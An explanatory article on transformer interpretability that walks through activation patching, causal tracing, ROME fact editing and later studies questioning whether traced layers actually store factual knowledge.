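# Separate memory pathways in transformers and the evidence for a functional split

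## What are layers, attention heads and memory in a transformer?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and an MLP, which works on one token position at a time. The model predicts the next token using information from both its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the text itself.

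Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study which layers and heads matter when a model recalls a fact, uses information from the prompt or continues a story. Some interpret the results as evidence of separate memory pathways. Others think the experiments make one overlapping process look divided. This section starts with the architecture because it rules out some meanings of "pathway".

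### One prompt, from input to output

The correct continuation of the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" is "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a nearly identical prompt to introduce their work on factual recall.

The model first splits the text into tokens. Different models split text differently, and a single name can become several tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for teaching interpretability methods to non-experts. For simplicity, we treat each of the eight words here as one token. The model looks up a vector for each token and adds information about its position. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its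 output. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

Let $h_i^{(l)}$ stand for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $l$. In a slightly shortened version of Meng and colleagues' notation, each layer adds two terms to the state it receives:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a + m$$

Here $a$ is the combined output of the attention heads and $m$ is the output of the MLP layer. In words: new state = old state + attention output + MLP output. In the usual design the MLP layer receives the state after the heads have added to it, so $m$ depends on $a$, though some GPT variants compute the two side by side. Nothing in the update overwrites the old state. A layer can erase earlier information only by adding its negative, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, saw hints that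 some heads and MLP neurons do exactly that.

Now consider one attention head at the last token, "of". The head multiplies the state at "of" by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the state at each of the eight positions by two other matrices to get a key and a value for each. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the query as a request, the key as an address and the value as the stored content. The better a key matches the query, the more of that position's value goes into the head's output. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the output as

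$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the state at position $j$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, which comes from the match between query and key. The weights over all available positions sum to one. The matrix $W_V$ determines what the head extracts, and $W_O$ determines how it writes the result back. Where a head reads from is therefore separate from what it copies. For example, a head might put nearly all its weight on "Needle" and copy only something about location.

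The condition $j \le i$ in the sum means that a position can use only itself and earlier positions. The state at "Needle" is therefore the same whether the prompt continues with "is in the city of" or "was designed by", so anything the model computes there about the Space Needle cannot depend on which fact is wanted.

The MLP layer has no access to other positions. It multiplies the state by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as the residual stream, applies a non-linear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. One influential account treats them as entries in a key-value memory, where "key" and "value" have different meanings than in attention. The MLP layer at "of" can contribute something about the Space Needle only after a head has brought that information over, so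 a model could not answer even this simple prompt with MLP layers alone.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the state at "of" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

### Why "pathway" needs care

Layers run in series. GPT-3 has 96, and every token passes through all of them. The standard design doesn't send factual questions through one block of layers and stories through another, but how much a layer's addition matters can vary from one prediction to the next. A "pathway" of layers can therefore only mean the layers whose additions make a difference to a given prediction.

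Heads are better candidates for separate routes because those within a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output. Elhage and colleagues note that a head works with a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to different parts of it and never interact. They analyze in detail only models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of the work. Zhao cautions that heads are not independent learners, because the model recombines what they retrieve.

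All of these components also share one residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues describe as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is crowded, since halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It can carry separate signals, but the design doesn't guarantee that they stay separate.

"Path" can also mean, more literally, one route through the layers. Each update only adds, so the final scores are a sum of contributions from every head, every MLP layer and the original token vector. Ferrando and colleagues expand this sum for a simplified model with two layers and one head in each. They leave out the MLP layers and the computation of attention weights. The model has four paths: one that skips both heads, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each further layer of this kind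 doubles the number, so ten layers give 1,024. All of these paths contribute to every prediction, and none is reserved for a particular task.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* also points out that the sum only describes a run that has already happened. If one early contribution changes, every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly, so the later terms change too. Subtracting a head's contribution from the sum therefore doesn't show what the model would have done without that head, which has to be tested by experiment.

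"Early" and "late" are also ambiguous, because they can refer to the order of layers or the order of tokens. In *From Observation to Intervention*, a comparison of memory research on brains and on language models, Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) warn against confusing the two. For example, the state at "Needle" in layer 30 comes earlier in the text but later in the stack than the state at "of" in layer 5.

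### Trained knowledge and prompt information

When a transformer runs, it can use information from its weights and from the prompt. Trained knowledge, which most papers call parametric knowledge, is information held in the weights after training. Prompt information is available only because it appears in the current text. Completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" requires trained knowledge. If the prompt begins with "The Space Needle has been moved to Oslo", the two sources conflict, because the weights support "Seattle" and the prompt supports "Oslo".

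The distinction is about where the content came from and does not settle which parts of the model handle it. A head that copies "Oslo" from the first sentence uses weights learned in training, even though the city itself comes from the text. "Seattle" can influence the output only after it becomes part of the residual stream, which also carries "Oslo". Researchers have to find out by experiment whether different heads or layers handle the two sources.

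### Three claims under one name

Papers and their readers use "memory pathway" for at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

A location claim is a claim that particular weights hold a piece of information. For the Space Needle, the claim might be that the matrices of a few MLP layers hold its link to Seattle.

A route claim is that certain components carry the information from the prompt to the output in a single prediction. Much work on circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task, makes claims of this sort. A head that only copies information from "Needle" to "of" can be essential to the route without storing anything about Seattle in its own weights. Salehjahromi and colleagues point out more generally that a strong causal effect may show an important step in a distributed process, and that a layer or neuron can help retrieve something without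 storing it.

A system claim is the claim that these components work independently of the rest, by their own rules. It is by far the strongest of the three, and most people would take "separate memory systems" to mean this. It requires that one set of components can do its job without the other. The usual evidence is a double dissociation, in which damage to each set harms a different task.

Finding where a model stores a fact, or the route it uses to recall it, is not enough to establish a memory system. The MLP layer that holds the fact may also be needed for grammar, and the routes for two tasks may share most of their attention heads. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers typically test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour and do not claim to have found the smallest one. Such a test does not show that other tasks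 leave the circuit unused, so it falls well short of showing that a circuit for factual recall is a memory system.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's output while the model runs, to see what fails. The researcher replaces the output with zero or, somewhat better, with its average over many texts, since zero has no special meaning inside the model. If the answer gets worse, the model was relying on that output for something in the prompt, which could be the fact or equally the language or sentence form. If the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret because other components may have compensated (self-repair).

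Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run of a model with the value from another run. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved value substituted, and checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift shows that the patched value carries information about that difference. Patching from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether the value is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the other direction tests whether the value is necessary to maintain the answer. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing is a variant that corrupts the run by adding noise to the subject's tokens.

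The choice of prompts determines what patching can identify. Swapping "The Colosseum is in the city of" for "The Colosseum is in the country of" changes the attribute but not the landmark, so patching between them identifies whatever selects the attribute. A patched value can also contain more than the answer. In the worked example in *PatchLens*, patching in the state from "Tower" at layer 20 changes the model's answer about the Colosseum from "Rome" to "Paris". But when Lincroft and colleagues apply the unembedding matrix directly to that state, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third.

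### The tasks

Studies of separate pathways compare some or all of five tasks. The prompts below are simple illustrations.

| Task | Example prompt | Continuation | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact recall | The Space Needle is in the city of | Seattle | Trained knowledge |
| Use of the prompt | The Space Needle has been moved to Oslo. The Space Needle is in the city of | Oslo | Prompt information |
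| Story continuation | Mara hid the letter under the floorboards. When her brother came home, he | Many are acceptable | Both |
| Recitation | Four score and seven years ago our fathers brought | forth | Trained knowledge, in fixed wording |
| Reasoning | Every blick is a dax. Mo is a blick, so Mo is a | dax | Prompt information, combined by a rule |

Fact recall and recitation both rely on trained knowledge, but a model should be able to recall a fact even when the wording changes, whereas recitation means reproducing a training passage word for word. The reasoning prompt uses invented words so that stored facts can't help. Copying also fails, because a head that found the earlier "Mo is a" and repeated the next word would produce the wrong answer, "blick".

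Story continuation suits these methods least, because a patching experiment usually scores one token against another, such as "Rome" against "Paris", and a story about Mara's brother could continue in many ways. Lincroft and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem in a workshop where philosophy students read predictions from the intermediate layers. The technique worked best when a prompt had a single predictable next token, and one student had to rewrite a rhyme to get the contrast they wanted.

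The five prompts also differ in ways unrelated to memory. Some are longer, some name a famous landmark, and one is in the English of 1863. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested. If a study finds one set of heads for landmarks and another for stories, the difference may come from sentence length or a famous name. Researchers have to rule that out before they can attribute the difference to the task.

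## How does causal tracing locate a fact?

Meng and colleagues designed causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching, to find where a model recalls a fact. Their results led to the claim that models recall facts in MLP layers near the middle of the stack. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment on newer architectures, and some have found that the results depend heavily on the setup.

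### Three runs of one prompt

Meng and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". As before, we treat each word as one token.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves the residual stream at every token and layer and records the probability the model assigns to "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space" and "Needle" before the first layer. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. The other words get no noise directly, but attention heads carry its effects from the subject to the words after it, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.

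The third run starts with the same noise, but at one token and one layer the researcher replaces the damaged state with the one saved from the clean run. The remaining layers then run without further interference. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state carried something the answer depends on. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a grid of scores, usually drawn as a heat map.

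Two formulas turn the runs into scores. Write $P(o)$ for the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the clean run and $P_*(o)$ for its probability in the corrupted run. The total effect is what the noise takes away:

$$\text{TE} = P(o) - P_*(o)$$

The indirect effect of the state at token $i$ and layer $l$ is what restoring that one state gives back:

$$\text{IE}(i,l) = P_{*,\ \text{clean}\ h_i^{(l)}}(o) - P_*(o)$$

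The numbers in this example are invented:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | |
| Corrupted | 0.10 | TE = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 |
| Restored at "Needle", layer 15 | 0.35 | IE = 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
| Restored at "Needle", layer 40 | 0.12 | IE = 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 |
| Restored at "downtown", layer 40 | 0.55 | IE = 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45 |

The three indirect effects add up to 0.72, which is more than the total effect, because the same information passes through several places. Restoring "Needle" at layer 15 also partly repairs "downtown" at layer 40, so the same information counts toward both indirect effects. An indirect effect of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that half of the fact is stored there.

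The choice of what to corrupt also limits what causal tracing can find. Because the noise is added to the subject, the method follows only information about the subject, which is just part of what the model needs to complete the sentence. Restoring the state at "The" has no effect, because that position comes before the subject and the noise never reaches it. The method also misses a component that uses "in downtown" to work out that a city should come next, if the component does this equally well in the corrupted run.

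### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues ran the experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They used 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and repeated each with ten samples of noise. The probability of the correct answer averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted runs. They report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

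The average indirect effect was large at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in the example) in the middle layers. The first result was expected because the model computes its prediction from that position, so restoring the final layer's state there must restore the answer completely. The effect at the subject token peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15, nearly half of the total effect. The paper's appendix gives an average restored probability of 15.0% for this site, which would put the effect nearer 6.5 points.

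The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so a peak there doesn't mean that layer 15 itself retrieved the fact. We would expect a peak somewhere in the middle because the state at "Needle" may not yet include much about "Space" in the lowest layers. In the highest layers, heads may already have copied the relevant information to the end of the prompt, so a repair at "Needle" comes too late.

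Meng and colleagues restored MLP and attention outputs separately to see which mattered. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. Its largest effect there came from restoring the ten layers centred on layer 32, which raised the probability to 16.5%, about 8 points above the corrupted level.

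The two sites also appeared in GPT-2 Medium and Large, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), though the peaks fell at different layers. Attention in the first few layers had a more visible role at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL.

### Freezing the MLP layers

Suppose restoring "Needle" at layer 5 brings back "Seattle". The main experiment does not show whether the state at layer 5 already contains the information about Seattle or contains only a clean version of the name, from which later MLP layers produce that information. The indirect effect is the same in both cases because it includes everything that later layers do with the restored state.

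Meng and colleagues separated the two cases by freezing the MLP layers at the token under study. They recorded each MLP output at that token in the corrupted run, then restored a clean state as before while forcing every later MLP layer at that token to give its recorded output. The restored state could still affect the answer through attention, but it could no longer change those MLP outputs.

Freezing the MLP layers removed the effect of restoring a state in the lowest layers, but barely changed the effect of restoring one in higher layers. Freezing attention instead produced no such difference between lower and higher layers. Clean information about the subject therefore has to pass through lower and middle MLP layers before it can help produce the answer.

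This is better evidence than the heat map alone that the MLP layers play a role, but it doesn't show what they do. They might look up "Seattle", or do something more basic, such as combining "Space" and "Needle" into one recognisable name. The frozen run is also artificial, since it combines a clean state with MLP outputs that the model computed from a noisy one. Meng and colleagues then tested the lookup idea by editing the weights.

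### Diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

All these models predict text from left to right, so the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name. In masked diffusion language models, by contrast, every position can use information from both sides. These models start with blanks (mask tokens) where the answer should go and fill them in over several steps.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two such models, LLaDA and Dream, and compared each with a left-to-right model of similar size. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. Because noise hurt some models more than others, Park and Jo divided each indirect effect by the total effect for the same fact, so that 100% means full recovery. They also sorted each model's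 facts by how confident the model was in the clean run:

| Model | Type | Peak recovery, least confident third of facts | Peak recovery, most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 72.6% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 17.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 33.6% | 52.6% |

The peak stayed in the same region in every group, but it was much weaker in the diffusion models. The gap remained when Park and Jo compared facts with similar clean probabilities, so confidence doesn't explain it. They conclude that recall in diffusion models is more distributed. The peak may also be weaker because a restored state in these models can take in fresh damage from the words on both sides of it, which would reduce the recovery wherever recall takes place.

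Of the two diffusion models, LLaDA is the better independent evidence because its developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so it could have inherited the pattern. In LLaDA, the effect peaks in the same location despite the different kind of training, but its peak is the weakest among the four models, so the finding of a concentrated effect only partly holds.

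A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with a block of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a successful restoration can be attributed to a single expert. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts at a time, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for a chosen wrong one. For each model, they used one set of 128 facts to pick a layer and another 128 to test it.

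In Qwen3, restoring the block at layer 44 of 48 widened the gap by 0.901. Restoring one expert alone widened it by 0.463, or 51.4% as much, which was more than other active experts in the same layer did. In Mixtral, restoring the block at the chosen layer, 19 of 32, widened the gap by 0.457, though layer 21 did slightly better on the test facts. Restoring the selected expert alone widened the gap by only 0.099, less than the other active expert typically did. The router's chosen pair worked better than other pairs, so the effect in Mixtral came from the two experts together.

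These results provide little evidence about the early site, because Lu and colleagues restored blocks only at the last token of the prompt. They do show that MLP-type components can also matter at that token, where the original study attributed the larger role to attention. Some of the facts may also be easier to complete than they look. In one example, the model has to complete "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" with "Virginia", which it could copy from the prompt.

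### Noise or a different landmark

The 2022 study and both of the 2026 studies damage the subject with noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in another real subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five of GPT-2 XL's MLP layers at a time at the last subject token.

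Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak hardly stood out with real replacements. Across window sizes, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the one with real replacements.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts more than the information about the subject, because the model never saw such inputs in training. They tested this on another task in a smaller model, GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names' roles exchanged. When they added noise, attention split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide this choice recovered the full logit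 difference between the names after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

They call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results from noise are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the replacement method gave the sharper peak. Part of the difference may also come from what each method removes. Noise destroys everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a famous building. Swapping in the Colosseum keeps the fact that it is a famous building and changes only what distinguishes the two. A component that helps the model recognise a landmark could therefore score high with noise but very low with a swap.

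Meng and colleagues tested several types of noise. Matching the noise to the natural spread of token vectors still gave usable traces, and so did corrupting the token after the subject. Noise with a third of the usual standard deviation barely hurt the model, so there was almost nothing to restore. None of these tests replaced the subject with another real one.

### Probability or score

The choice of measure can move the effect from one token to another. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

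| How the subject was corrupted | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise was used to corrupt the subject and effects were measured by logit difference, the middle tokens of the subject had more total effect than the last one. The special role of the last subject token is thus partly a result of measuring probability.

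Probability exaggerates large effects because it doesn't rise in proportion to the score. If an answer starts at 1%, raising its score by 1, with the other scores unchanged, brings it to about 2.7%. Raising its score by 4 instead brings it to about 36%. The second increase in score is four times the first, but the gain in probability is about twenty times as large. A moderately larger effect at one site can therefore look like a sharp peak when measured in probability.

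Components that work against the correct answer are also hard to detect using probability. If corruption has already pushed the probability close to zero, restoring such a component can't push it much lower. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend measuring logit difference instead. They also recommend corrupting the prompt with real replacements wherever a suitable one exists.

### How wide is the peak?

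The 6.6-point figure for the MLP layers comes from restoring a window of ten consecutive layers together. The strongest window was centred on layer 17 and covered layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model. A window this wide can't pinpoint the location, because a single decisive layer would raise the score of all ten windows that include it.

Restoring neighbouring layers together can also make the peak higher. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers one at a time, summed the effects over neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With the original study's noise and probability measure, joint restoration gave a peak 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum, for windows of three, five and ten layers. The peak for individual layers, at layer 15, was fairly weak.

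They suggest two explanations for why restoring several layers together has a larger effect. It may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between the layers. Or the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone, in which case the effect is real but can't be attributed to any single layer.

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, that effects don't simply add up. When they intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small, the joint effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Their prompts for this test concerned gender bias, so the result doesn't show how large the difference would be for facts. It does mean that neither a list of single-layer scores nor a single window can show how much each layer contributes.

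### One fact in different words

If a trace showed where a model keeps a fact, rewording the prompt shouldn't move the peak much. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, which presents a tool for exploring where models process knowledge, tried this on GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt, with "Paris" as the answer | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
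| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

For the Space Needle, the trace peaked at layer 18 with one wording and at layer 14 with two others. These are a handful of examples, and Benz and colleagues say firm conclusions would need a deeper study. They object to using the trace to pick out a single layer, but note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model.

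The last two Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", and GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its clean states at "Tower" are identical in every layer. If the peaks are at that token, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from the rest of the sentence or from the random noise. The peak depends on how the model uses information about the subject at later words, as well as on where it produces that information.

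In the two Space Needle prompts that use the words "in downtown", "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 2 or 3. It no longer appeared that early when Benz and colleagues moved "downtown" earlier in the sentence. They think the model was linking the word "downtown" directly to "Seattle". Adding noise to the subject leaves that link in place, so the trace can't measure how much the link contributes to the answer.

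### Individual facts and grammar

The two sites in the original study come from averages over 1,000 prompts, and Meng and colleagues show several individual facts that don't fit the pattern. For the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the model was guessing from a French title. In another case, the model seems to have used the word "performing" to guess that someone played the piano. The researchers had selected prompts that the model completed correctly, but this doesn't exclude correct guesses.

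Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the exceptions are common. They report that many factual traces lack the division between early MLP layers and late attention, but they don't give a count. One of their examples comes from the original paper and shows MLP effects at both sites. When they repeated the averaging, the division reappeared, though the late site also showed a weaker MLP effect. The average pattern is therefore reproducible, but it doesn't reliably describe how the model handles any particular fact.

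Causal tracing gave a different pattern for grammar than for facts. When the model had to choose a noun that matched a word such as "this" or "those", the early MLP site and late attention site did not appear. When it had to choose a verb that matched its subject, the MLP effects were strongest in layers 30 to 35 and the attention effects around layer 25, so attention came first.

This could mean that GPT-2 XL handles facts and grammar by different routes, but the prompts are also structured differently. In "Tracy praises those lucky guys", only one word separates "those" from the noun that has to match it. A factual prompt usually has several words between the subject and the answer, so an early and a late site can appear at clearly separate positions. Niu and colleagues reject the idea that the patterns mark a boundary between facts and grammar, because many of the factual traces don't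 show the two sites either.

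## Does the layer that tracing picks out hold the fact?

Suppose that restoring the middle MLP layers at "Needle" brings back "Seattle". This trace is a result about one run of the model, so it doesn't show on its own that the weights of those layers hold the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.

Meng and colleagues proposed a mechanism that would justify the conclusion. In their hypothesis, a middle MLP layer receives a state that identifies the subject, then adds properties the model has memorised about it. Several layers do this in turn, and attention in higher layers copies the accumulated result to the end of the prompt. To test this, they rewrote the weights of one such layer and checked whether the model's answer changed.

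### Rewriting one layer

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only the second matrix, $W$, of one MLP layer. This matrix turns the layer's neuron values into its output. They treat $W$ as a memory in which a pattern of neuron values is the key and the resulting output is the value.

To make the model believe that the Space Needle is in Paris, the researcher first needs the key for "Space Needle". ROME runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts, records the neuron values at the last subject token and averages them. This gives the key $k_*$. ROME then searches for an output vector, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" when inserted at that token. The search penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. The last step changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

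$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

Multiplying the added term by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the output the researcher wants and the current one. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. After an edit that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

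Meng and colleagues also tried the edit at different layers and tokens. It generalised best at the last subject token in layer 18, close to the middle layers where the tracing effect had peaked. They took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Both peaks come from averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the agreement holds for individual facts. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, facts with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to edit there than facts with a weak one.

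They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they recorded the largest tracing effect at any token, as a fraction of the probability that the noise had removed. They then edited each fact at nine different layers in separate trials and calculated a rewrite score:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

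Here $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model gives this answer with certainty.

At layer 6, the usual place to edit GPT-J with ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could explain:

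| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Because the edits nearly always worked, there was little variation between facts for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly how much worse the last layer was.

But the result doesn't depend only on this ceiling. Hase and colleagues tried three other editing procedures and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the goal most similar to tracing.

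If ROME can write a new answer into layer 1 or layer 25 almost as successfully as into layer 6, then its success at layer 6 is very little evidence of where the old answer was.

### Can the storage claim survive?

Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures where the model's internal states carry information during a run, while editing measures where a change to the weights can change the answer. They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But if the two methods measure different things, a mismatch between their results doesn't count against the trace, and a successful edit doesn't support it either. Successful edits were the main evidence for storage.

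Another defence is Meng and colleagues' conjecture, in the original paper, that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, so we shouldn't expect one layer to stand out. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. The two groups rely on conflicting earlier evidence. Meng and colleagues cite work in which exchanging layers barely changed a model's behaviour, while Hase and colleagues cite work in which it did great damage. The conjecture also covers only middle layers, so it doesn't explain why edits succeed near both ends of the stack.

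The problem could also be that tracing is too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) tests a method that selects individual neurons. On GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, this method outperformed editors based on causal tracing, especially at leaving other knowledge unchanged. The paper attributes ROME's excessive changes to tracing's focus on the subject. That is plausible, since ROME uses the same key for "Space Needle" whatever words follow the name.

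*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) used an experiment on truthfulness to show that even if edits work better at one location, this doesn't establish that the model encodes the information there. Earlier researchers had picked the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Shifting the outputs of those heads made the model more truthful, and Wang and Veitch confirmed that the same kind of shift at random heads did much less. This difference looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness, but it doesn't establish that they do.

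Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for a given set of heads. With these stronger edits, 16 random heads often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the result of training all the heads' output matrices. Five of the 24 random heads they tested were each enough on their own, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location. Their experiment edited attention heads to change a broad behaviour, so it doesn't directly refute a claim about single facts in MLP layers. But ROME succeeds across almost all of GPT-J, as we would expect if the same problem affects facts.

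*Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) still describes ROME and its successor MEMIT as strong evidence that local interventions can edit some forms of knowledge. That is accurate, but showing where researchers can change an answer doesn't show where the model stores it.

### Minimal and alternative paths

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject's name before the model can answer. They did this without editing, using Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers) with 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which should continue with "German".

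Their first operation, lock, takes the state at the subject's tokens after one layer and feeds it unchanged to all later layers at those tokens. The other tokens run normally and can still attend to the subject. If the model still answers "German", the later layers didn't need to process the name any further. The earliest layer where this worked was 4.61 on average in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts needed processing up to layer 15 or even 20.

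The second operation, isolate, tests a chosen subset of the earlier layers. The researchers feed the subject's original token vectors into the first chosen layer, that layer's output into the next chosen layer, and so on. In the skipped layers, they insert states from a run about someone else, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still outputs "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name.

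A greedy search then builds the path by repeatedly making the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the paper's illustration, locking works from layer 9. Jumping from the token vectors straight into layer 4 still gives "German", but jumping into layer 5 gives "English", so the search goes to layer 4 first. From there, the longest successful jump is to layer 8. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search without requiring it to finish by the layer where locking first works.

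| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The path lengths count the token vectors as one step. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than Llama, where two thirds of the primary paths use every layer up to the end of the path. But recall usually takes several layers in both models.

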